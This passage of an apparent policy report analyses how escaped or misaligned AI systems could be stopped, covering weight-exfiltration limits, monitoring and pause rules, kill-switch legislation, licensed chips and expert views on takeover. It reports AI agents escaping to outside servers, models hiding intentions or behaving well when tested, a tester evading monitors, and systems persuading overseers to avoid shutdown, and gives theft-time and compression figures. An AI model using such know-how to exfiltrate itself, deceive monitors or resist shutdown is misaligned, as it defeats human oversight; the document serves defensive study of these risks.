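The takedown also took a lot of preparation, during which the botnet kept stealing money. That delay was bearable because the software changed only when its developers changed it. An AI agent might notice the preparations and respond within hours. Even the human developers recovered fairly quickly, with a new version of GameOver Zeus circulating by July 2014, and the man whom prosecutors accused of running the botnet was never arrested. An AI agent could likewise return after defenders had shut down every running copy if its weights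 or text files survived on a single disk.

### How hardware gives a system away

AI models need much more powerful hardware than ordinary malware does. GameOver Zeus could run unnoticed on an old home PC, but Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would need at least seven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, this means using an eight-chip server, which draws about 10 kilowatts when busy, as much as eight average American homes. Someone who ran it in a house would notice the noise, the heat and the electricity bill.

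The same server is hard to notice in a data centre that uses 30 megawatts, because it draws only about 1/3,000 of the power. However, the building has an operator, an inventory and a customer who pays for each machine, so investigators have records to search. The records help only if the customer's account is genuine or the theft is visible. In the Brown example, the agent used a real customer's account to hide its activity.

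A large model could avoid big servers by dividing itself among many home computers, but it would run slowly. Petals, a volunteer project that started in 2022, spread a model with 176 billion weights across consumer GPUs and produced about one word fragment per second. At that speed, an agent would need more than eleven days for a long task that required a million fragments.

Small models are much harder to find. At half a byte per weight, Qwen3.6-27B is 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end gaming card, and people own millions of these cards. Barnett and colleagues rate controls on consumer hardware as technologically immature. An escaped system therefore faces a tradeoff between being as capable as possible and being hard to find, but this tradeoff shrinks each time developers fit more ability into a small model.

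### Who may order a stop

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety policies differed on when to escalate a problem, and governments relied heavily on developers to detect one. They recommended mandatory reporting, agreed procedures and regular exercises. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

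American lawmakers have concentrated on the power to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to suspend users, stop a model from answering requests and shut it down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

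The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or gaining access to its own weights without permission, so the Secretary could sometimes act before there were deaths or large losses. Suspicion alone would not be enough, though even a slight suspicion can justify stopping a system while the developer still has the only copy.

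A company would have to obey an order while it appealed. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, which would keep the stop reversible and save evidence. If it ignored the order, it could be fined up to $20 million a day, and the government could also sue. The maximum fine is about 11% of what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone might not be much of a threat to the largest companies.

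The bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It covers companies that offer such a system to others as a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, though officials could revise these definitions. It would mostly strengthen the second and third steps of the Brown ladder. The mid-sized firm in the Brown example would probably fall outside it, as would someone running an open model at home. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". It is debatable whether that would have excluded OpenAI's July incident, which began in a test and ended on another company's servers.

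Hall reported that the bill was still in committee on September 15, and it will expire with the current session unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described a rival Senate proposal the same day, along with a proposed ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill. None had a date for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone.

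Senator Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. Kennedy can still pursue the bill through committee and a vote, which is slower.

On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Such an order directs state agencies, but a governor generally needs legislation to impose new duties on private companies. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed the order as a proposal, alongside the bills in Congress.

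Colgan and colleagues argue that current American proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but give too little detail on how to carry out the decision. This criticism seems fair for systems that have spread. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to shut down its own model, which it can usually do already, but would not give officials a quick way to reach a data centre operator, a dozen internet carriers and a utility. European law has a similar gap. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the EU's AI Act requires mechanisms for safely deactivating systems but doesn't address a system that escapes human control.

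The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in mid-September. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) quotes the objection that the superintelligences would come from the United States anyway. A British order could do little about a model on American servers, but if copies of an escaped system were running in British data centres, officials would need a way to have them switched off, wherever the system had been built.

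## Measures meant to keep stopping cheap, and how well they work

Officials have few good options once a system has spread, so it makes sense to protect their ability to stop it early, while stopping is still easy. Under the earlier formula, a stop is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds C/(sL). A protective measure can raise s (the chance that a stop works), lower C (the cost of stopping), or help overseers notice danger before C has risen and s has fallen.

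Many such measures come under *AI control*, the attempt to keep a system safe to use and possible to stop even if its aims are bad. The developer has to show that a model with bad aims could do little harm, rather than prove that its aims are good, which nobody can yet do reliably. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes an approach of this kind, with isolated environments during research, close monitoring of models that staff use, and further safeguards after release. Supporters of AI control mostly recommend it for models that are dangerous but not far more capable than people, and few expect it to contain a superintelligence.

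### Securing the weights

Keeping the weights on the developer's computers is the obvious defence against escape and theft. In 2024 RAND warned that if AI advanced quickly, this would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. It sorted defences into five levels. The lowest would probably stop amateurs, while the highest could plausibly stop the most important operations of the most capable states.

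*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest security level. The developer's research network must have no connection to the outside world, and the computers that handle model weights must be in a separate part of that network, which runs only approved software. Two people must authorise critical operations. The hardware must also limit how fast data can leave, even if all the other measures fail and nobody notices.

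A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works because model weights take up far more space than text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests a limit high enough for regular backups but low enough that staff could detect and stop an unauthorised copy before it finished.

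A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection carrying 1 gigabit per second could transfer the file in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 200 days. The table repeats this calculation for smaller files, assuming that the thief, who could be a person or the model itself, uses the whole allowance each day. The last column also assumes that defenders have a 2% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a figure invented for illustration.

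| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabytes a day | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 200 days | 2% |
| A trillion weights at half a byte each, like Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 50 days | 36% |
| The 2,000 GB file, compressed sixteenfold | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12.5 days | 78% |
| 27 billion weights at half a byte each, like Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 32 hours | 97% |

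The cap protects the first file well but the last hardly at all, and its protection depends heavily on detection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but assumes a 0.1% daily chance of detection, because a careful attacker would try to stay inconspicuous. At that rate, a theft lasting 200 days would go unnoticed 82% of the time.

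Compression helps a thief more than it helps the developer, because the developer needs the compressed model to run quickly, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about sixteenfold, and after repair its score on a standard knowledge test had fallen only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When a model with 7 billion weights was compressed roughly tenfold and given less repair training, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, on a test where guessing earns 25%.

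Brown and colleagues think that larger models may compress better, perhaps 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not fully test whether such a model still worked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes sixteenfold compression, to about one bit per weight, as likely to be feasible, but it relies on earlier work from the same group. The 12.5 days in the table is therefore a reasonable worry for a trillion-weight model, though it is not a measured result.

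An upload cap protects small models less, even if thieves don't compress them. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. These are guesses, and Greenblatt disclaims expertise in security. Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had started to favour smaller models. However, newer models do much of their work in long written reasoning that users don't need to receive, which helps defenders because that reasoning can stay in the data centre.

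The cap restricts ordinary use as well as theft. Brown and colleagues estimate that 10 gigabytes a day would be enough to send about 330,000 people ten pages of text each, or about nine people half an hour of generated video each. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Greenblatt proposes keeping a weaker model outside the data centre to predict what the stronger one will write, so that the stronger model only has to send corrections. In a small experiment, this reduced the data to less than one bit per *token*, or word fragment, though Greenblatt had hoped for a tenth of a bit.

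Checking that outgoing text is what the model should have produced can also slow the theft of its weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that such checks would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200, if 1,000 gigabytes of traffic leave each day. They tested the method on open-weight models of up to 30 billion weights, so their estimate for the much larger 1-terabyte model is an extrapolation.

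The strictest security would also limit how developers can train and use their models. Under the draft standard, a developer might not be able to train one model across several sites, because too little data could pass between them. A model on a network with no outside connection also can't answer customers over the internet. That matters less for the kind of company Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind, one whose models do its own AI research. They want developers to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029, and warn that new buildings and chips take years to prepare.

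Weaker versions are already in use. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it limited outgoing data and required two people to authorise some actions, as part of its protection against non-state attackers. It expected the first version to be imperfect. We can't tell from Anthropic's report or the experiments on small models how often a leading model would fail to get out if it tried.

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap stops being adequate when a model is no longer much larger than the output people need from it. Their draft has no measures specific to a misaligned model, though they expect defences against spies to help. Greenblatt notes that the cap also doesn't prevent someone from running the model inside the data centre without permission. Overseers would have to discover such a rogue deployment some other way.

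### Monitoring with a duty to act

A cap on outgoing data only slows a transfer, which gives people more time to notice it. In the July 2026 incident, 54 days passed between the agents first reaching the internet and OpenAI beginning to halt the runs. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, 540 gigabytes could have left in that time, enough for the 500-gigabyte file in the table but not the 2-terabyte one.

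OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

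The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which suits a model that is only on its developer's servers. In the earlier illustration, a 1% chance of danger was enough to justify temporarily stopping such a model. An alarming event that trained staff can't explain in half an hour probably meets that standard.

If OpenAI had rated the alert severe, the new rule would have changed at least one decision in the July incident. On June 27, responders correctly identified what the agents were doing but advised that a stop wasn't necessary. The rule would have required a pause because the alert wasn't false. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin halting the runs, about eleven times the new limit. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and staff who expect hacking in a hacking test might give a similar alert a lower rating.

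OpenAI has also stopped a model early, though no one outside the company had been harmed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built better tests. An employee who posts as roon, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, observed that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though doing so slowed its own research. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but thought it was a bad sign that it was news.

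OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown. On November 9, it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a similar product that Salesforce sells to businesses that use agents. It can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. An operator who can stop one agent without stopping the others loses less by acting on a weak suspicion. Salesforce says a stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but the product can block only the credentials it has on record.

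The main objection to a duty to pause is that false alarms add up. A company with two severe false alarms a week, each leading to a four-hour pause, would lose about 5% of its running time. A research project could tolerate that loss, but a competitor without the rule would gain ground, and tired responders might start dismissing alerts to keep work moving. Automatic shutdown prevents responders from dismissing alerts, but it increases the lost time because nobody can cancel a mistaken pause before it starts. Pausing an agent that helps run a hospital could itself do harm.

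Monitoring also takes computing power. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman says OpenAI has moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitors.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes automated review of agents' activity, with people responding to what the system flags. Outside testers have found gaps in AI companies' monitoring. A deeper problem is that monitors rely heavily on models' written reasoning. Fortune notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Monitoring that relies on written reasoning would become much less useful once models could do difficult work without writing their plans down, or could write misleading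 ones.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to document the safety of any leading reinforcement learning run before they continue it, even if no alert has occurred. This would reverse the usual default, under which a run continues unless someone finds a reason to stop it. The aim is a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that earlier models didn't show.

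### Preparing to do without a system

The measures against dependence are mostly ordinary business planning. An organisation lists the jobs it has given to a model, finds a substitute for each, writes down how to switch, and practises switching. For some jobs it may decide not to use AI, or to use it only alongside people who could take over the same day.

These preparations lower C. Suppose they reduce it from 60 to 20 in the earlier illustration. If overseers can still reach every copy, the threshold for stopping falls from about 6% to 2%. If copies have spread and the stop has only a 10% chance of working, the threshold falls from 60% to 20%. Preparation therefore helps most when the stop is least likely to work.

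A substitute can work well when only one model is lost. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, many users moved to an older model automatically. The Pentagon needed months to move most of its Claude workflows, which suggests that a substitute helps much less if nobody has tested it beforehand. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep tested exit plans for the technology suppliers behind their critical functions. Such a plan might cover switching from one AI company to another, but it doesn't have to cover losing all of them.

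Software companies have shown that rehearsed stops can be practical. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to design services that survive the loss. This is an easier test than switching off an AI model, because Netflix has identical servers ready to take over. A hospital or utility could run a closer rehearsal by working without its AI systems for a day and measuring what went wrong. This might also keep staff in practice, which matters if AI use caused the decline reported in the Polish colonoscopy study.

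These measures have obvious costs that are hard to defend in a budget. A firm has to pay for a second supplier, for drills, and for people whose skills it rarely uses, and if nothing goes wrong the money looks wasted. Keeping AI out of a critical service altogether may be a greater loss, since patients or customers go without whatever benefit it would have brought. Competition makes both approaches harder to sustain, because an organisation that keeps its fallback staff will have higher costs than one that dismisses them, as long as both still have the system.

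The best substitute, an open-weight model on the defender's own machines, reduces dependence on one developer but can also increase the spread of copies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight the July intrusion. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need wide access to tools nearly as good as the leading models within hours or even minutes. An open-weight model meets that need because no company or government can withdraw it, which also means that nobody could stop every copy if the model turned out to be dangerous.

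Substitution fails when neither another available system nor people can do the job. A hospital can go back to human radiologists only while there are enough of them. If a model does research or runs equipment in ways that no person understands, a continuity plan could at best make the loss of the service orderly.

### Keeping overseers independent

An overseer is harder to sway if they don't work with the system every day, don't lose money when it stops, and have some evidence that didn't come through the system. Separation of duties also helps by dividing a decision among people, so that influencing one of them isn't enough.

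Security rules usually require two people for a dangerous action. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues applies this rule to critical operations involving weights. The same rule would be a mistake for a shutdown, because a system could then prevent it by persuading just one of the two to refuse. A better rule lets any one overseer stop a system and requires several to agree before restarting it.

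Suppose three overseers vote on whether to stop a dangerous system, and the system has a 30% chance of persuading any one of them not to. If they decide independently and one vote is enough to stop it, the system avoids the stop only 2.7% of the time. If stopping it takes a majority, it avoids the stop about 22% of the time, and if all three have to agree, about 66%. But if all three rely on the same misleading summary and so make the same decision, the figure is 30% under every rule, so overseers need separate sources of information as well as separate votes.

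The evidence for these measures comes mainly from security against human insiders. Some of the benefit probably carries over to AI systems, but none of the persuasion experiments tested a panel of trained overseers against a model resisting shutdown. Full independence is also hard to achieve. The outside investigators at OpenAI relied on the company for access and on one of the models involved in the attack for analysis.

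Letting any one person stop a system will produce more false alarms, and an outsider who knows less about the work may cause more of them than an insider would. A company can tolerate false alarms if stops are brief and easy to undo. They are much less acceptable when people depend on the system, because a single nervous or malicious overseer could do real damage by stopping it. So this arrangement works best while stopping the system causes little disruption, and it loses support as people come to depend on the system more.

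No amount of separation will help if a system can persuade almost anyone. If it had a 90% chance of persuading each overseer, it would avoid shutdown 73% of the time even under the most cautious version of the rule. Advocates of human oversight don't specify the point at which they expect systems to become this persuasive.

### Chips that need permission to run

Controls on a developer's own servers can't stop copies running elsewhere. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. One version would give each chip a licence that expires unless an authority renews it. Officials could then stop a copy without finding it or persuading the owner of the building where it runs to act, provided they knew which licences to refuse to renew.

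Under a 30-day licence, an escaped system could keep running for up to a month, and if its copies doubled every ten days, there would be eight times as many by then. A one-hour licence would let officials act quickly, but a fault at the licensing authority would soon stop every hospital and business that used the chips. If officials didn't know which chips an escaped system was using, they might have to choose between refusing a great many licences and letting it run.

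Versions of this technology exist, but Axios reports that the think tank thinks developers would have to harden them against determined attempts to bypass them. Thiergart and colleagues say that chip security features need years of development, and that manufacturers of current AI chips don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks. Someone who owns a chip can take as long as they like to attack it physically. Countries with access to the technology would also have to ensure that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism. The millions of chips already in use would remain outside the scheme until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

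The main political objection is that whoever issues the licences could disable chips used by a rival country's AI industry, a company it disliked, or a critic. A thief who stole the issuer's keys might be able to do the same. Buyers abroad would have good reason to prefer chips without the mechanism. Even if governments overcame these problems, licensing would do little about a dangerous model small enough to run on a gaming card. The cap on outgoing data also becomes less effective as capable models get smaller.

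### An international "Off Switch"

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want countries to prepare to halt dangerous AI development together. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means of doing this on demand. Governments would need to know where advanced chips were, be able to check what they were doing, and have agreed ways to enforce restrictions. Licensed chips could be one component. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses another, a physical limit on the links between small groups of chips, so that nobody could combine them for a large training run.

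Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt because they think current development will probably lead to human extinction. But they argue that people who disagree should still want the ability to halt, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security. This argument is strong when the danger is uncertain, because developing that ability early keeps the option open, and the largest downside comes only if governments use it. It also fits Collingridge's advice to keep a technology correctable when nobody can predict its effects.

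They acknowledge that the scheme would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and isn't a complete strategy. In a world with an Off Switch and a halt, they rate the risks of misuse, war and losing control of AI as low, and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium. These ratings are their own judgements about a world in which countries have already built and used the switch, so they are little evidence of how likely countries are to agree.

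Getting states to agree is the main difficulty. A state that expects to win a race has little reason to help build a means of stopping it, and each state has to trust that the others aren't training models in secret. The commitment problem from the theory of war applies here too. Inspectors can look for secret training as long as it needs tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. If developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer, inspection will become much harder.

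No international off switch exists, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work. It would have to be used before a dangerous system had spread widely. Halting new training would keep matters from getting worse, but it wouldn't stop copies already running on other people's hardware.

### Giving a model the goal of being shut down

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* explores a way to remove a system's motive to resist being stopped, whereas the other measures assume that it might resist. The idea follows earlier work by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson. Developers would make shutdown the model's main goal and useful work its second. As long as the model couldn't shut itself down, its best option would be to do the work. A model capable enough to be dangerous would also be able to reach its off switch, and would use it.

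To arrange this, Conitzer imagines two layers of confinement with the switch between them. The inner layer is deliberately weak, so that a model with any worrying ability can get through it. The outer layer is as strong as people can make it. For example, developers worried that the model might gain unrestricted internet access could set up a web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the method would prevent people from ever creating a dangerously capable system, if four assumptions hold:

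- Every dangerous level of ability is above some lower level that is enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test a model between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That model does immediately use the switch.
- People then stop building stronger models.

Conitzer offers this simple proof to show how much the method requires. The first assumption fails if developers overlook a dangerous ability, and the second fails if ability jumps suddenly. The third requires developers to give the model exactly the goal they intended, which present training methods can't guarantee. Conitzer also wonders whether a sophisticated system might delay its own shutdown to help similar systems shut down, in the hope that they would do the same for it.

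The fourth assumption seems the least realistic. If a company's best model keeps switching itself off, the company can't sell it, and the easy remedy is to make the switch harder to reach. Conitzer warns that doing this without first learning why the model shut down would defeat the purpose. People might also rely for years on a model that couldn't reach its switch, until it found a way to reach it and shut down without warning.

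The goal of being shut down could also conflict with other safeguards. If responders pause any activity that sets off a severe alert, a model with this goal might set one off on purpose. Under OpenAI's rule, threatening behaviour would be a fairly reliable way for the model to get itself shut down. Developers would have to make sure that it could always do so more easily by harmless means than by harmful ones.

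No experiments on leading models back the proposal, so its support is theoretical. Conitzer expects little direct downside, mainly the computing power that a model wastes looking for a way to shut down, and thinks good design could limit even that. Developers could combine the proposal with every other measure. Conitzer doesn't regard it as a reason to develop AI faster.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

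A developer can make any stop easier to undo by keeping the model's weights. Anthropic has promised to do this for every model it has released publicly, and OpenAI locked away the weights of the experimental model behind the July incident. Storing a 2-terabyte model would cost about $40 a month, at a typical cloud price of roughly two cents per gigabyte a month. Running it again costs far more, because the developer has to find chips and maintain compatible software.

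The returns of GPT-4o in 2025 and Fable 5 in 2026 show that developers can bring a model back quickly. Both models had been gone for less than three weeks, so these cases are weaker evidence about restoring one after several years. A retired model that can still do the job may also replace its successor if the successor has to stop, so preserving models can reduce dependence on the successor as well as make a shutdown reversible.

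Preservation is hardest to justify for the models that people would most want to stop. A stored file can't act, but someone could steal it, or a later manager under commercial pressure could decide to run it again. Deleting every known copy would reduce both risks, but overseers would lose the chance to study what went wrong and to correct a mistaken stop. For most models, it is probably better to keep the file offline and require several people to approve its use. The case for deletion is stronger for more dangerous models, so overseers should rely less on being able to reverse a stop for those models.

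## Expert judgement on when the window closes

Secure data centres take years to build, and no international off switch exists. Whether such measures could be ready in time depends on how the preventive window closes, and experts hold four main views on this. They disagree about whether evidence of danger will become strong enough to justify a stop before stopping becomes too difficult or costly.

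### Suddenly, and perhaps unseen

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what he calls a *treacherous turn*. An AI system has aims that its developers would reject. While it is too weak to resist the developers, it cooperates if it understands that people would switch it off or retrain it for revealing those aims. Once nobody can stop it, it acts on its real aims.

As in the earlier example of a system that gains by waiting, overseers can learn very little about the system's aims from its good behaviour. So they get clear evidence of danger at about the time they can no longer act on it.

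Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take an even bleaker view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow a model through training instead of designing it part by part, and so can't choose its aims precisely. Developers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

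Evidence against this view is hard to identify because the view is compatible with good behaviour right up to the end. The best evidence would probably be a long series of systems that reveal bad aims early and clumsily, with later systems no better at hiding them than earlier ones. The July 2026 agents fit that pattern so far, since they wrote down their plans quite openly. But some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour seemed to depend on recognising tests. Bostrom's supporters can also reply that people catch only the systems too weak to hide their aims.

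Critics answer that nobody gives an untried system much power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a system to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones, and they treat deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on throughout. Such trials would catch a careless system, but a treacherous one would pass them all, so this argument depends on developers having another way to detect bad aims or limiting what a system could do with them.

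### By degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. In its account, voting, strikes and boycotts help make governments and markets serve people, but it matters more, if less visibly, that these institutions can't function without people. Pay for labour has been around 60% of the American economy for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people willing to staff the police. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work, every state could end up in a similar position.

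Competition pushes institutions to loosen human oversight of AI. A company that insists on close oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals in the same way. Firms and workers will also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, perhaps years before it does. This is a serious problem for anyone who may later want to switch a system off, because the people who could have taken over its work will never have learned how to do it.

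Kulveit and colleagues don't expect institutions to rescue one another. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy what they need again, but they now depend for money on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Meanwhile the economy may be growing and crime falling, so there may be no obvious moment to object.

In this account, the off switch may work perfectly and every system may do what its operator asks. But the losses a shutdown would cause grow until nobody with the power to order one wants it, and the people who do want it have lost their influence.

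Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). Organisations use AI to pursue what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and drift away from what they wanted, which was less crime. In Christiano's account, this gradual loss of control can also prepare the way for an abrupt one. Once automated systems run much of society, some shock could make many of them fail or turn against people at the same time, and by then people couldn't manage without them.

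This view is easier to test than the treacherous turn. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. If AI systems took on far more work while people still made the decisions and earned about the same share of income, that would count strongly against the argument. A more direct test is whether organisations can take work back from AI systems and give it to people. The Pentagon's move away from Claude doesn't show whether they can, since most of the work seems to have gone to other AI models.

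*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Over several decades, voters, courts or recessions could interrupt the process at many points. Those who expect a sudden takeover object instead that a system able to replace people in almost every job might well be able to seize control before the gradual process finished.

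### Not soon, because adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most reassuring answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology can still be important, since both of those transformed society. Their argument depends on separating the invention of a method from the products built on it and from people's adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of a language model, which is a method, and an AI code editor, which is a product. Some people then use the editor to make simple apps, and they change their habits to take full advantage of it only later.

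Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption trails technical ability by decades in work where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to reorganise and regulators have to be satisfied. Benchmark scores measure only progress in methods, so they can rise very quickly while little changes in hospitals. If they are right, dependence will grow slowly, and people will have time to add audits, fail-safes and circuit breakers as they learn where systems go wrong.

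*AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea of a very fast rise in AI capability and deliberately does not look beyond the world it describes. It also sets out a worldview instead of answering opponents point by point, so it says less about what would happen if capability did rise very fast.

Rapid adoption of AI in dangerous work, with no fallback, would be evidence against the essay's view. By February 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, the Pentagon already relied on Claude in classified work. That is a striking exception to decades of delay, but it is only one institution, and it is unclear how much Claude influenced decisions. The withdrawal of Fable 5 fits the essay better, since most customers barely needed the newest model.

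*AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A stronger objection is that a system can become dangerous before anyone outside its developer adopts it, as OpenAI's experimental model did in July. AI companies also face few of the barriers that slow adoption in hospitals, so they can use their own models almost immediately. If those models speed up AI research, a developer could build an extremely capable system before most hospitals had approved its predecessor.

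### Later, if developers use AI control

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris make a more limited claim in Redwood Research's 2024 report *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They think developers would need no fundamental research breakthrough to apply AI control, which doesn't rely on a model having good aims, to the first systems useful enough to transform society. Developers could then use powerful models safely for some time, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris think they should use that time to learn how to give still more powerful models good aims.

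This approach is attractive because developers can test it now. A company can ask a skilled team to play a hostile model and see whether its defences hold. If such teams kept beating well-funded defences, the case for the approach would weaken considerably. METR's tester got past Anthropic's monitors, though better monitoring would have exposed the plan.

The approach can also fail if the defences work but nobody makes good use of the time. Christiano, in the interview described below, gives no current method better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend something similar, but Christiano makes it sound more like a last resort. Kulveit and colleagues raise a different objection, that institutions could still stop needing people even if every individual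 system were obedient.

### Christiano's warnings

Christiano's position has shifted. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually. In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he warned the audience that it would be "on the crazier end". He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Two months later, according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he began the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

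Christiano defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems are running things and a person who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military.

The numbers come from three occasions and rest on different assumptions, which headlines have tended to leave out. The September figures are from *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), and the last three are from *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026).

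| Date in 2026 | Period | Estimate | Assumption about the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | One year | 4% risk of losing control | All possibilities considered |
| September | Three years | 15% risk of losing control | All possibilities considered |
| November 9 | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" for a takeover | As rapid as possible |
| November 16 | One year | More like a 10% than a 1% risk of takeover | Not specified |
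| November 16 | One year | Significantly more than a 10% risk of takeover | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much |
| November 16 | One year | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence | No slowdown |

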